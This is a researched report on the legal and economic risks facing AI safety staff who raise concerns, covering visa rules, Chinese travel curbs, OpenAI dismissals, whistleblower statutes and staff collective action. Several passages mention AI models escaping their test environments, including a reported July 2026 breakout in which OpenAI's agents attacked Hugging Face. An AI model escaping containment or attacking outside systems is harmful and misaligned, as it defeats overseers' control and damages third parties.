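On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers who would get their visas abroad. The fee did not cover renewals or foreign students already in the United States who switched to an H-1B, according to Financial Express' *Trump extends $100K H-1B fee for another year*.

A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee on 8 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026), the court held that the fee was in effect a tax, which the president's power over entry did not allow him to impose, and that the agencies had broken federal rules in introducing it. A court in Washington, D.C., had upheld the fee in December 2025, and both rulings went to appeal. On 24 July the appeals court in Boston refused to let the government collect the fee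 during the Massachusetts appeal.

Trump nevertheless extended the fee on 18 September, to 21 September 2027. Court orders were still blocking its collection in late October, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that payments had accompanied more than 700 petitions by the time of the extension, which would total at least $70 million. Also on 18 September, Trump ordered officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of American workers when they decide on H-1B petitions, including those already filed.

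The government proposed a second fee, of $103,265, in August 2026. It would apply to petitions under the annual cap and so would also cover first-time applicants already in the United States, such as foreign students, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. TechNet, a trade association that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the government to withdraw it. On 13 November, Pabian Law (2026) still listed the fee as a proposal.

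Neither fee would normally apply when a rival hires an H-1B worker who is already in the country and has a place under the cap. The fees raise the cost of hiring new foreign recruits but not a competitor's staff, so they could slightly increase the number of offers that current visa holders receive. Raghu Shivakumar, a recruiter quoted by Business Today, called $100,000 "a rounding error" for the top AI companies compared with missing the right researcher. It would be a more significant expense for a small non-profit evaluator. Such an evaluator could avoid the proposed fee by hiring outside the cap, but the $100,000 fee had no general exception for non-profits.

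A third measure would abolish the 60-day grace period that holders of the H-1B, the O-1 and several other visas have after losing their jobs. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the proposal on 11 September 2026 and took comments for 60 days, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. DHS must consider the comments before issuing a final rule, and the grace period remains available until such a rule takes effect.

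Under the proposal, the dismissed evaluator would be in the country unlawfully from 4 December, the day after her job ended, unless she had another right to stay. A job offer that morning would generally come too late for her to switch employers without leaving the country. The new employer could still petition for her to return, but it might have to pay the $100,000 fee if her visa had expired and the courts had revived the fee.

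Suppose this raised her chance of losing the right to stay from 30 to 80 per cent. The table gives the expected immigration loss for three choices, again assuming a 10 per cent chance of dismissal if she speaks while employed.

| Choice | With the 60 days | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a rival with an offer in hand | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Speak while employed | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Resign in protest without another job | $150,000 | $400,000 |

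Under the proposal, an employee would lose much more by objecting or resigning on principle, but it would be no harder for a rival to hire her away.

DHS argued that employers could give the jobs to equally qualified Americans or petition for the workers again. Gabriel Chin, a law professor quoted in Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss*, saw "no legitimate reason" to make people leave because they were changing jobs, since many had lived in the country for years. A developer could soften the effect of losing the grace period by giving foreign staff two months' paid notice before dismissal, but immigration officials might not accept this if the employee did no work during the notice period.

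### How many staff hold H-1Bs

Business Today, citing Business Insider's analysis of federal labour data, reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in January to March 2025 to 59 in the same months of 2026. OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63.

The word "certified" suggests that these are labor condition applications, the first step in the process. One application can cover several workers, and employers need them for transfers and extensions as well as new hires. The figures show that both companies were sponsoring more people, but Anthropic did not necessarily hire 59 foreign workers that quarter. Its rapid growth accounts for much of the increase.

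Anthropic also had 219 H-1B beneficiaries approved over fiscal years 2021 to 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. This figure comes from USCIS and counts approvals, the later step. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that it is not a count of the current workforce. Some of the 219 may have left or obtained green cards. Even if all of them still worked at Anthropic on H-1Bs, they would make up only about 4 per cent of its 5,300 staff.

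The share of staff who depend on a visa is probably higher, because the H-1B figures leave out O-1 holders and recent graduates working on student visas. Neither dataset identifies safety staff. In a team of 25 evaluators, a 4 per cent share would be one person, but that person might be the only one able to run a particular test.

According to the same analysis, certified applications fell by 64 per cent at Google, 30 per cent at Amazon and 20 per cent at Microsoft. If these companies are also less willing to sponsor people who have just lost their jobs, a dismissed evaluator would depend more on the few AI developers that are still expanding.

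### Anthropic's warning to investors

The government can also put pressure on a sponsor. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 registration statement that its engagement with policymakers and its public statements on AI safety could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". It listed this risk alongside investigations, enforcement and licensing restrictions. The filing does not show that the government has taken any visa action against Anthropic's staff or plans to.

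Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. The warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is therefore weak evidence of how likely such action is. Anthropic did have grounds for concern, because in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to drop limits on military uses, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing does not name Trump and that Anthropic told investors it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy.

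Rahman reports that the government suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from PERM, the first stage of most employer-sponsored green cards. Rahman does not connect the suspensions with the companies' views on AI. A similar suspension at Anthropic would delay green cards for staff who had not completed that stage, and give them a reason to move to a company that could still sponsor them.

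In such a case, an employee would suffer for what her employer had said. A company that campaigns for strict AI laws might put its foreign staff at risk, and some of them might quietly prefer it to campaign less. To avoid this risk, a developer could also discourage its researchers from criticising the government in public.

Visa holders also have reason to be careful about what they post online. In 2025 the State Department began reviewing the online presence of all H-1B applicants and told them to make their social media profiles public. It says the reviews help identify people who may be inadmissible, for instance as threats to national security. There is no report that it has refused an AI researcher a visa over a post about safety. A researcher who has to renew her visa abroad may still hesitate to post, because she cannot know how an official will interpret what she writes.

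### China's limits on travel

American immigration rules can force a foreign researcher to leave the country when her job ends, whereas China's reported travel restrictions are meant to keep researchers with valuable knowledge in the country.

The first reports date from March 2025. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, Beijing was then advising AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of data leaks, technology theft and poaching. The Wall Street Journal reported that the advice also covered leading researchers but was not a ban. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. That would be a restriction imposed by an employer, though the state may have prompted it.

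In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had tightened its travel controls (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). Some people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any trip abroad, whereas some engineers had previously only had to report their plans. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer, and had notified people including founders, researchers and executives.

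In late September, Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). Extending the rule to families would make executives who are allowed to travel less likely to stay abroad.

Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources for both stories. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions about the first. Many other outlets carried the news, but several only repeated Bloomberg's reporting, so the number of articles does not add to the evidence. The reports are plausible because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. It also barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase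 of the firm, according to the Financial Times.

The best-documented measure, a set of published rules from China's cabinet, the State Council, is also the least specific to AI. Since 15 September 2026, the rules have allowed exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who break the law while abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define such offences vaguely, and that only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly the rules applied.

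None of these reports mentions safety staff. Officials might leave an evaluator at DeepSeek off the list because she does not build models, or include her because she knows their weaknesses. Capability researchers seem more likely to need permission to travel, since officials select people for their strategic importance.

People on the list mainly lose the chance to work abroad. The reports describe no restriction on moving between Chinese companies, as about 30 ByteDance specialists did when they joined Tencent. A Chinese researcher would stay on the list after changing jobs, whereas a worker on a US visa can end an employer's control by finding a new sponsor. The listed researcher might also find it harder to discuss a hazard in person with foreign colleagues, and she could lose the right to travel if officials treated what she told those colleagues as a technology leak.

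The controls may also deter some recruits from joining Chinese developers. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said that China had done a very good job of bringing talent home, but that these returns might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese student finishing a doctorate in California might decide to stay there, and would then need an American sponsor.

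## Dismissals at OpenAI and whistleblower protection

In much of the United States, neither citizens nor visa holders have strong legal protection if they are dismissed for reporting a danger that involves no breach of the law, though dismissal has worse consequences for visa holders. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In January 2026 it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, over alleged sex discrimination, which she denies. Both had raised security or safety concerns beforehand, and OpenAI says those concerns played no part in its decisions.

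### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to members of the board. He says that managers were unhappy he had gone to the board and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

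The alleged leak concerned a different document, in which he had collected ideas about safety and security on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive, and he described this as normal practice at OpenAI. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team four years from July 2023. By his account, OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming with its investigators, and told him that the security memo was why it was dismissing him instead of giving him another warning.

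OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that Leopold Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his departure. It disagreed with his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident in question and told the board about it before he joined. If so, either he was wrong about what prompted him to contact the board or the two sides were talking about different incidents. He admits sharing an internal document outside the company. The dispute is over whether the document was confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for sharing it.

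### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Beiermeister. She had told colleagues that the company's planned "adult mode", which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, could harm users. She had also said that OpenAI's safeguards could not reliably block child-exploitation content or keep teenagers away from adult material. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of these objections.

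OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation absolutely false. The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

Outsiders can't judge the complaint without its details. An executive can be right about a product and still treat a colleague badly. A company can also pursue a complaint, valid or not, more eagerly when it finds the accused person inconvenient.

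### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Under at-will employment, a weak explanation for a dismissal does not prove retaliation. The employee has to show that the law protects her report and that the report influenced the decision to dismiss her. Most of the evidence is in managers' messages and the memories of colleagues who still work for the company.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a two-step test that several American statutes already use. The employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Ganz and Koch would also presume retaliation if the employer acts against her within 90 days of the report. California has applied a similar presumption, which the employer can rebut,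 to some reports since 2024.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the memo tipped its decision toward dismissal. This would help him at the first step, but he would need a document or a witness to confirm it. OpenAI could reply that it would have dismissed anyone who sent the second document to outsiders, and American whistleblower laws do not generally protect disclosures to fellow researchers. The 90-day presumption would not have helped him, because he was dismissed several months after the memo.

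Beiermeister's dismissal came soon enough after her objections for such a presumption to apply, if the law protected those objections. California law might protect an objection based on a reasonable belief that the product would break laws on child-exploitation material, but probably not one based on a belief that legal erotica would harm adults. OpenAI has not published any of the most useful evidence: when the complaint against her arrived, who decided to act on it and how the company had treated other staff accused of similar conduct.

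Ganz and Koch use the term "duty speech" for warnings from people whose job is to find hazards, and note that American states do not protect it consistently. An employer can argue that an evaluator who reported a failed test was only doing her job and therefore was not a whistleblower.

Timing is also weak evidence of retaliation for people in these jobs. If an evaluator raises a concern every two months, any dismissal would come within 90 days of one. Employers can fairly object that the presumption would cover almost every dismissal of an active evaluator, including deserved ones. But without it, she would have to prove her managers' motives from records they control.

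### Restricted projects, leak investigations and vetting

Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security, and OpenAI has since tightened it considerably. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had put sensitive projects into "tents", so that staff could discuss a project only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. OpenAI also used fingerprint checks for some rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. When Anthropic strengthened its own protections in May 2025, it required two people to authorise some types of access to model weights.

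Developers also try to identify employees who leak information. In February 2025 Meta said it had dismissed about 20 employees for leaking. A year later The Information reported that OpenAI's investigators gave news stories to a special version of ChatGPT, which searched internal documents and staff messages for the likely source. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had also tightened their screening of staff and applicants because of the threat of Chinese espionage.

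In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous training run and can remove the model's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, recommended that developers reduce the number of people with access to the weights and set up programmes against insider threats.

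In September 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill covering AI suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would require these companies to describe their vetting, access controls and defences against insiders, recertify the information at least every 90 days, and report anything that posed an acute national security risk within 72 hours. Banks said the Pentagon needed visibility "to stop insider threats". If the bill passed, a developer with a large contract at stake might investigate any unexplained disclosure, including a lawful report to a regulator, as a security breach.

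### What an evaluator can no longer see

Restricted access can leave a safety employee with only part of the evidence. She may know that a model tried to leave its test environment, but not whether engineers on another project have fixed the weakness or whether the same thing happened with an earlier model. If she reports the attempt, the company can say she misunderstood. If she first asks to see the other project's files, her request creates a record that investigators can use later.

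Anonymity is also harder to keep on small projects. If 400 people can read a test report and one of them discloses it anonymously, each has on average a 1-in-400 chance of being the source. If only eight people can read it, the average chance is one in eight, and if two of the eight had objected to the release, managers will probably suspect those two. An anonymous reporting channel offers little protection when the content of a disclosure identifies its source.

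A developer can limit this damage without giving more people access to the weights. It could admit one evaluator from outside the product team to every restricted project, or let the board read the access logs. Koch's non-profit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, also offers a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts can say whether a result would be alarming in principle, but not what the company has done about it.

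### California's SB 53

An evaluator may believe that a new model could escape from its test environment, but that her employer is breaking no law. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American statute written for employees in this position. It protects only "covered employees", whose work involves critical safety risks. An evaluator who runs containment tests almost certainly qualifies.

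The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. METR (2026) lists loss of control among the routes to such harm, alongside weapons of mass destruction and autonomous crimes such as cyberattacks. An escape therefore falls under one of these routes, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that it could do harm on this scale.

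If an employee thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model will escape and a 1 per cent chance that an escaped model would cause a catastrophe, she is reporting a 0.3 per cent risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has no numerical threshold for a "material" risk, and courts have had little time to supply one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. An employee who had accurately predicted that attack, and nothing worse, would probably have had no protection under this part of the law.

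A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what the company is doing about their reports. The statute does not protect disclosure to journalists.

An employee can also report a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If the framework requires a containment test before internal use and managers skip it, she can report a violation of law without having to predict a catastrophe. A developer can reduce its exposure to such reports by committing to less in its framework.

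### The dispute over SB 53's late amendments

SB 53 still covered contractors in July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Amendments made between 2 and 5 September narrowed its scope, San Francisco Public Press found by comparing versions of the bill. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a hazard would cause enough harm.

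Rosenberg overstates the burden, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. The newspaper is also too sweeping in listing SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, since the law covers reports of a foreseeable catastrophic risk. But it is right about who lost coverage. If SB 53 covered only the people whom Glass.ai counted as full-time safety staff, about 97 per cent of employees at the four developers would have no protection under it. They could still report violations of law under California's general whistleblower statute. According to the newspaper, comparable laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

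Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said shortly after it passed that he could not recall the details of the late changes. He defended the result as a "very bold new step" because it protects people who report practices that may not violate the law, and he thought it applied both before and after harm occurs. His office would not say who had taken part in the negotiations.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended limiting who is protected because more people might use the protection unfairly if too many had it, and because developers wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid being dragged into disputes. His argument would be stronger if the bill protected leaks to the press. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a hazard reveals no secret to a competitor, and the bill already excludes invented complaints by requiring reasonable cause.

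### New York and Illinois

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and leaves whistleblowing to an older statute, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Section 740 protects employees who reasonably believe that an activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. It covers current and former employees in any job, and many independent contractors. They can tell a supervisor or a public body, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to the public body. There are exceptions to this requirement, for instance when they reasonably fear that managers would destroy evidence.

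Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025. Its Whistleblower Act protects employees who report a practice that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They can report to supervisors, company officers, board members or public bodies. Sayidali and colleagues overlook Illinois when they write that states mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and name New York as the only exception.

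An evaluator in New York therefore has better protection for this warning than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. She does not have to show that 50 people might die. But neither state's statute was written for AI, and a judge would have to decide how specific a danger is when nobody knows what an escaped model would do.

### The European directive

The 2019 whistleblower directive of the European Union (EU) protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report.

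The directive does not protect reports of danger as such, so the evaluator has to connect the possible escape to a legal duty. Making that connection is easier in Europe than in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Her employer might be breaking the act if it had not taken adequate steps to contain the model. She can report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely, and she needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. Many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which includes whistleblower protections, as METR notes.

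European law also gives the employee more protection if the company dismisses her. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation and the company must justify its decision. The authority that receives her report normally has seven days to acknowledge it and three months to give feedback. She may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public.

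The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. An employee in California could use it, but European employment law would probably not stop her American employer from dismissing her. Google DeepMind's staff in London rely on British law instead.

The table compares the protection she would have for this one warning.

| Law | Who is covered | When a possible escape qualifies | Where she may report it |
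|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | It could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities |
| New York Labor Law | Current and former employees, many contractors | The danger is substantial and specific | A supervisor, then a public body |
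| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | The danger is substantial and specific | Supervisors, officers, directors, public bodies |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, applicants and others | Poor containment may breach the AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | The danger is substantial and specific, and the company failed to respond appropriately | Managers, regulators, the US attorney general, Congress |

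### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The Senate bill would give staff in every state a right to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. An evaluator who had seen a model probe the boundaries of its test environment that week could address all three factors fairly well, but one who feared that some future model might escape would have a weak case.

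The bill adds a condition that government employees do not face. It covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting this phrase because it could double what a whistleblower has to prove. If the evaluator warned her manager and the company made one small change to its network settings, the company could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the law did not protect her. Restricted access would make the condition even harder to meet, since she might be unable to learn how the company responded.

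The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology, including by theft. Aschenbrenner's memo appears to fit this description closely. His report to the board would probably have been protected too, because the bill covers internal reports to people with authority to investigate. OpenAI could still have cited the document he sent to outsiders as grounds for dismissing him.

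If the employer retaliates, the employee can get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation. Suppose the evaluator earns $25,000 a month, does no other work and wins after two years. She has lost $600,000 in salary and would receive $1.2 million. If $500,000 of her equity would also have vested in that time, and counts as pay, she would receive a further $1 million. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name unvested equity because they say the case law on it is unsettled.

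They also want the bill to ban retaliation through an employee's visa and to let courts order relief before a case ends. Without such early relief, a visa holder could be entitled to reinstatement only after her 60-day grace period had run out and she had left the country. The bill would not cover staff of independent evaluation organisations unless Congress extended it to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

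Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons put nearly identical protections into a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Congress passes the defence bill every year, so the amendment had a better chance than the original bill, which had been in committee since May 2025. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

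*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill on 1 December. Neither version of the protections was law by then. If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic's staff gained some federal protection when the company listed its shares in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, and the Supreme Court extended this protection to contractors' employees in 2014. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Court held that a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. An evaluator could use the act if Anthropic told investors that a model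 had passed a containment test it had failed, but not if the company had said nothing false.

### The FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act that included whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In July they turned the draft's core into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, reports that the new bill omits the whistleblower protection entirely.

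The omission fits poorly with the rest of the bill. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody. Members of the public, including employees, could report incidents to a new official at the Commerce Department. The largest developers would have to give outside auditors access to their "personnel", according to the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). An auditor could therefore interview the evaluator about a possible escape, but the bill would not stop her employer from dismissing her for answering frankly.

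FRONTIER could also weaken protection in the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the act would bar state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for these risks, and names SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. General whistleblower laws such as New York's would survive. SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive too, since retaliation is not one of the barred subjects, but the act could remove the state duties whose breach employees can now report. Whistleblower groups made this argument about an earlier proposal in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). They supported the federal whistleblower bill but refused to accept it in exchange for overriding state AI laws.

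By late November Trahan was rewriting FRONTIER so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and were still taking advice on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but does not mention protection for staff. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different measure under the same name.

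Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that Wiener, who was elected to Congress in November, also wants federal AI whistleblower protections. He may have to defend the narrow definition in SB 53 if colleagues propose to copy it.

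### Who reveals corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed about 17 per cent of the cases that management did not disclose itself, more than either auditors or the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators also revealed many. Detection depended on several groups, and people often found fraud in the course of other work, much as a capability researcher may notice a hazard that no evaluator has tested for.

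Ganz and Koch give a higher figure, attributing 40 per cent of detected fraud to whistleblowers and 16.5 per cent to internal audits. They take it from a law review article by Sonia Katyal, and the two estimates cover different kinds of cases. By either estimate, staff are an important source of information even in an industry with compulsory accounts and outside auditors. AI developers have fewer such checks, so regulators probably depend more on the developers' staff.

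In 82 per cent of the study's cases with a named employee, the company dismissed the whistleblower, pushed her into resigning or significantly changed her duties. Like Beri and Baker's figures, this rate is a poor guide to the usual risk, because it comes only from cases that became public.

### Whether rewards would help

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also compared industries. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Such claims are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees there revealed 41 per cent of the frauds. In industries where the reward was mostly unavailable, employees revealed 14 per cent. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large. The study found no sign that the reward produced more frivolous suits.

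The SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent at companies newly exposed to such rewards. If they are right, offering rewards can change what companies do even when nobody claims one.

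Neither SB 53 nor FRONTIER provides for whistleblower rewards, and nor does the Senate whistleblower bill. SB 53's fines are also much smaller than the SEC's. Its maximum fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million before passage. If the evaluator received a share of that at the SEC's percentages, she would get between $100,000 and $300,000, well below the $725,000 that losing her job would cost her. FRONTIER would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a 30-day breach could bring a $30 million fine. A share of $3 million to $9 million would easily cover her loss.

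Large rewards could also do harm. An employee might wait for a violation to grow before reporting it, or go straight to the government about a fault that her manager would have fixed quickly. Evaluators might stop sharing doubts with colleagues for fear that the colleagues would claim the money first.

A share of a fine would not help an evaluator who fears that an AI model will escape if her employer is breaking no law, because there would be no fine. She would need money that did not depend on a penalty, such as the legal defence grants that the AI Whistleblower Initiative offers. Such a grant could pay her lawyer, but it would have to be very large to replace her equity.

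## Collective action by staff

An employee who objects alone depends on whistleblower law, which often doesn't cover her. Staff who object together can also protect each other, because a company cannot dismiss everyone it needs. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator's employer can dismiss and sue at most 20 of a protest's signers, and picks them at random. She has $925,000 at risk as an employed critic, and her expected loss falls as more colleagues sign.

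| People who sign | Her chance of dismissal | Her expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | $462,500 |
| 200 | 10% | $92,500 |
| 700 | 2.9% | about $26,400 |

The first people to sign take the largest risk, so many wait to see who else signs. Managers are also more likely to single out the organisers than to pick people at random.

### The threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chair. By Monday, staff were signing a letter demanding that every director resign and that both men be reinstated. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 signatures, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*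 later reported more than 700, out of roughly 770 employees.

The signatories could move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI subsidiary. According to the letter, quoted in Fortune (2023), Microsoft had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees". Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said publicly that it would match their pay. The signatories could easily use their skills at Microsoft, since it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology. California law also prevented OpenAI from enforcing noncompetes against them.

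The board, by contrast, could not have run the company with the few dozen people who had not signed. A researcher quoted by The Guardian wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Within two days of the letter, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board that included one of the directors who had dismissed him.

Staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, staff would have lost the sale and probably most of the value of their units. Many therefore had a stronger reason to want Altman back than to work for Microsoft. Nobody can know how many would have moved, but the threat worked because the board could not safely assume they were bluffing.

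The episode is poor evidence of what staff thought about safety. The board's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors, so it could in principle have stopped the company from releasing a dangerous model. It was also the only body that could dismiss the chief executive, and staff used their power against it. But the board had not given a safety reason for dismissing him, and the letter complained that it had offered no evidence for its allegations. In the text printed by DailyAI, the signatories also claimed that their work on AI safety and governance "shapes global norms" and that the board had jeopardised it. Someone who cared a great deal about safety could have signed to keep the safety teams together. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led Superalignment and had voted as a director to remove Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision.

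An employee could also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, to save the tender offer or because nearly everyone else had signed. All these motives favored signing, which is why the staff were so united. If the board had published proof that Altman was hiding a dangerous test result, the safety staff might have wanted him gone, even though their shares would still have given them a reason to support his return.

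### DeepMind's campaign against military work

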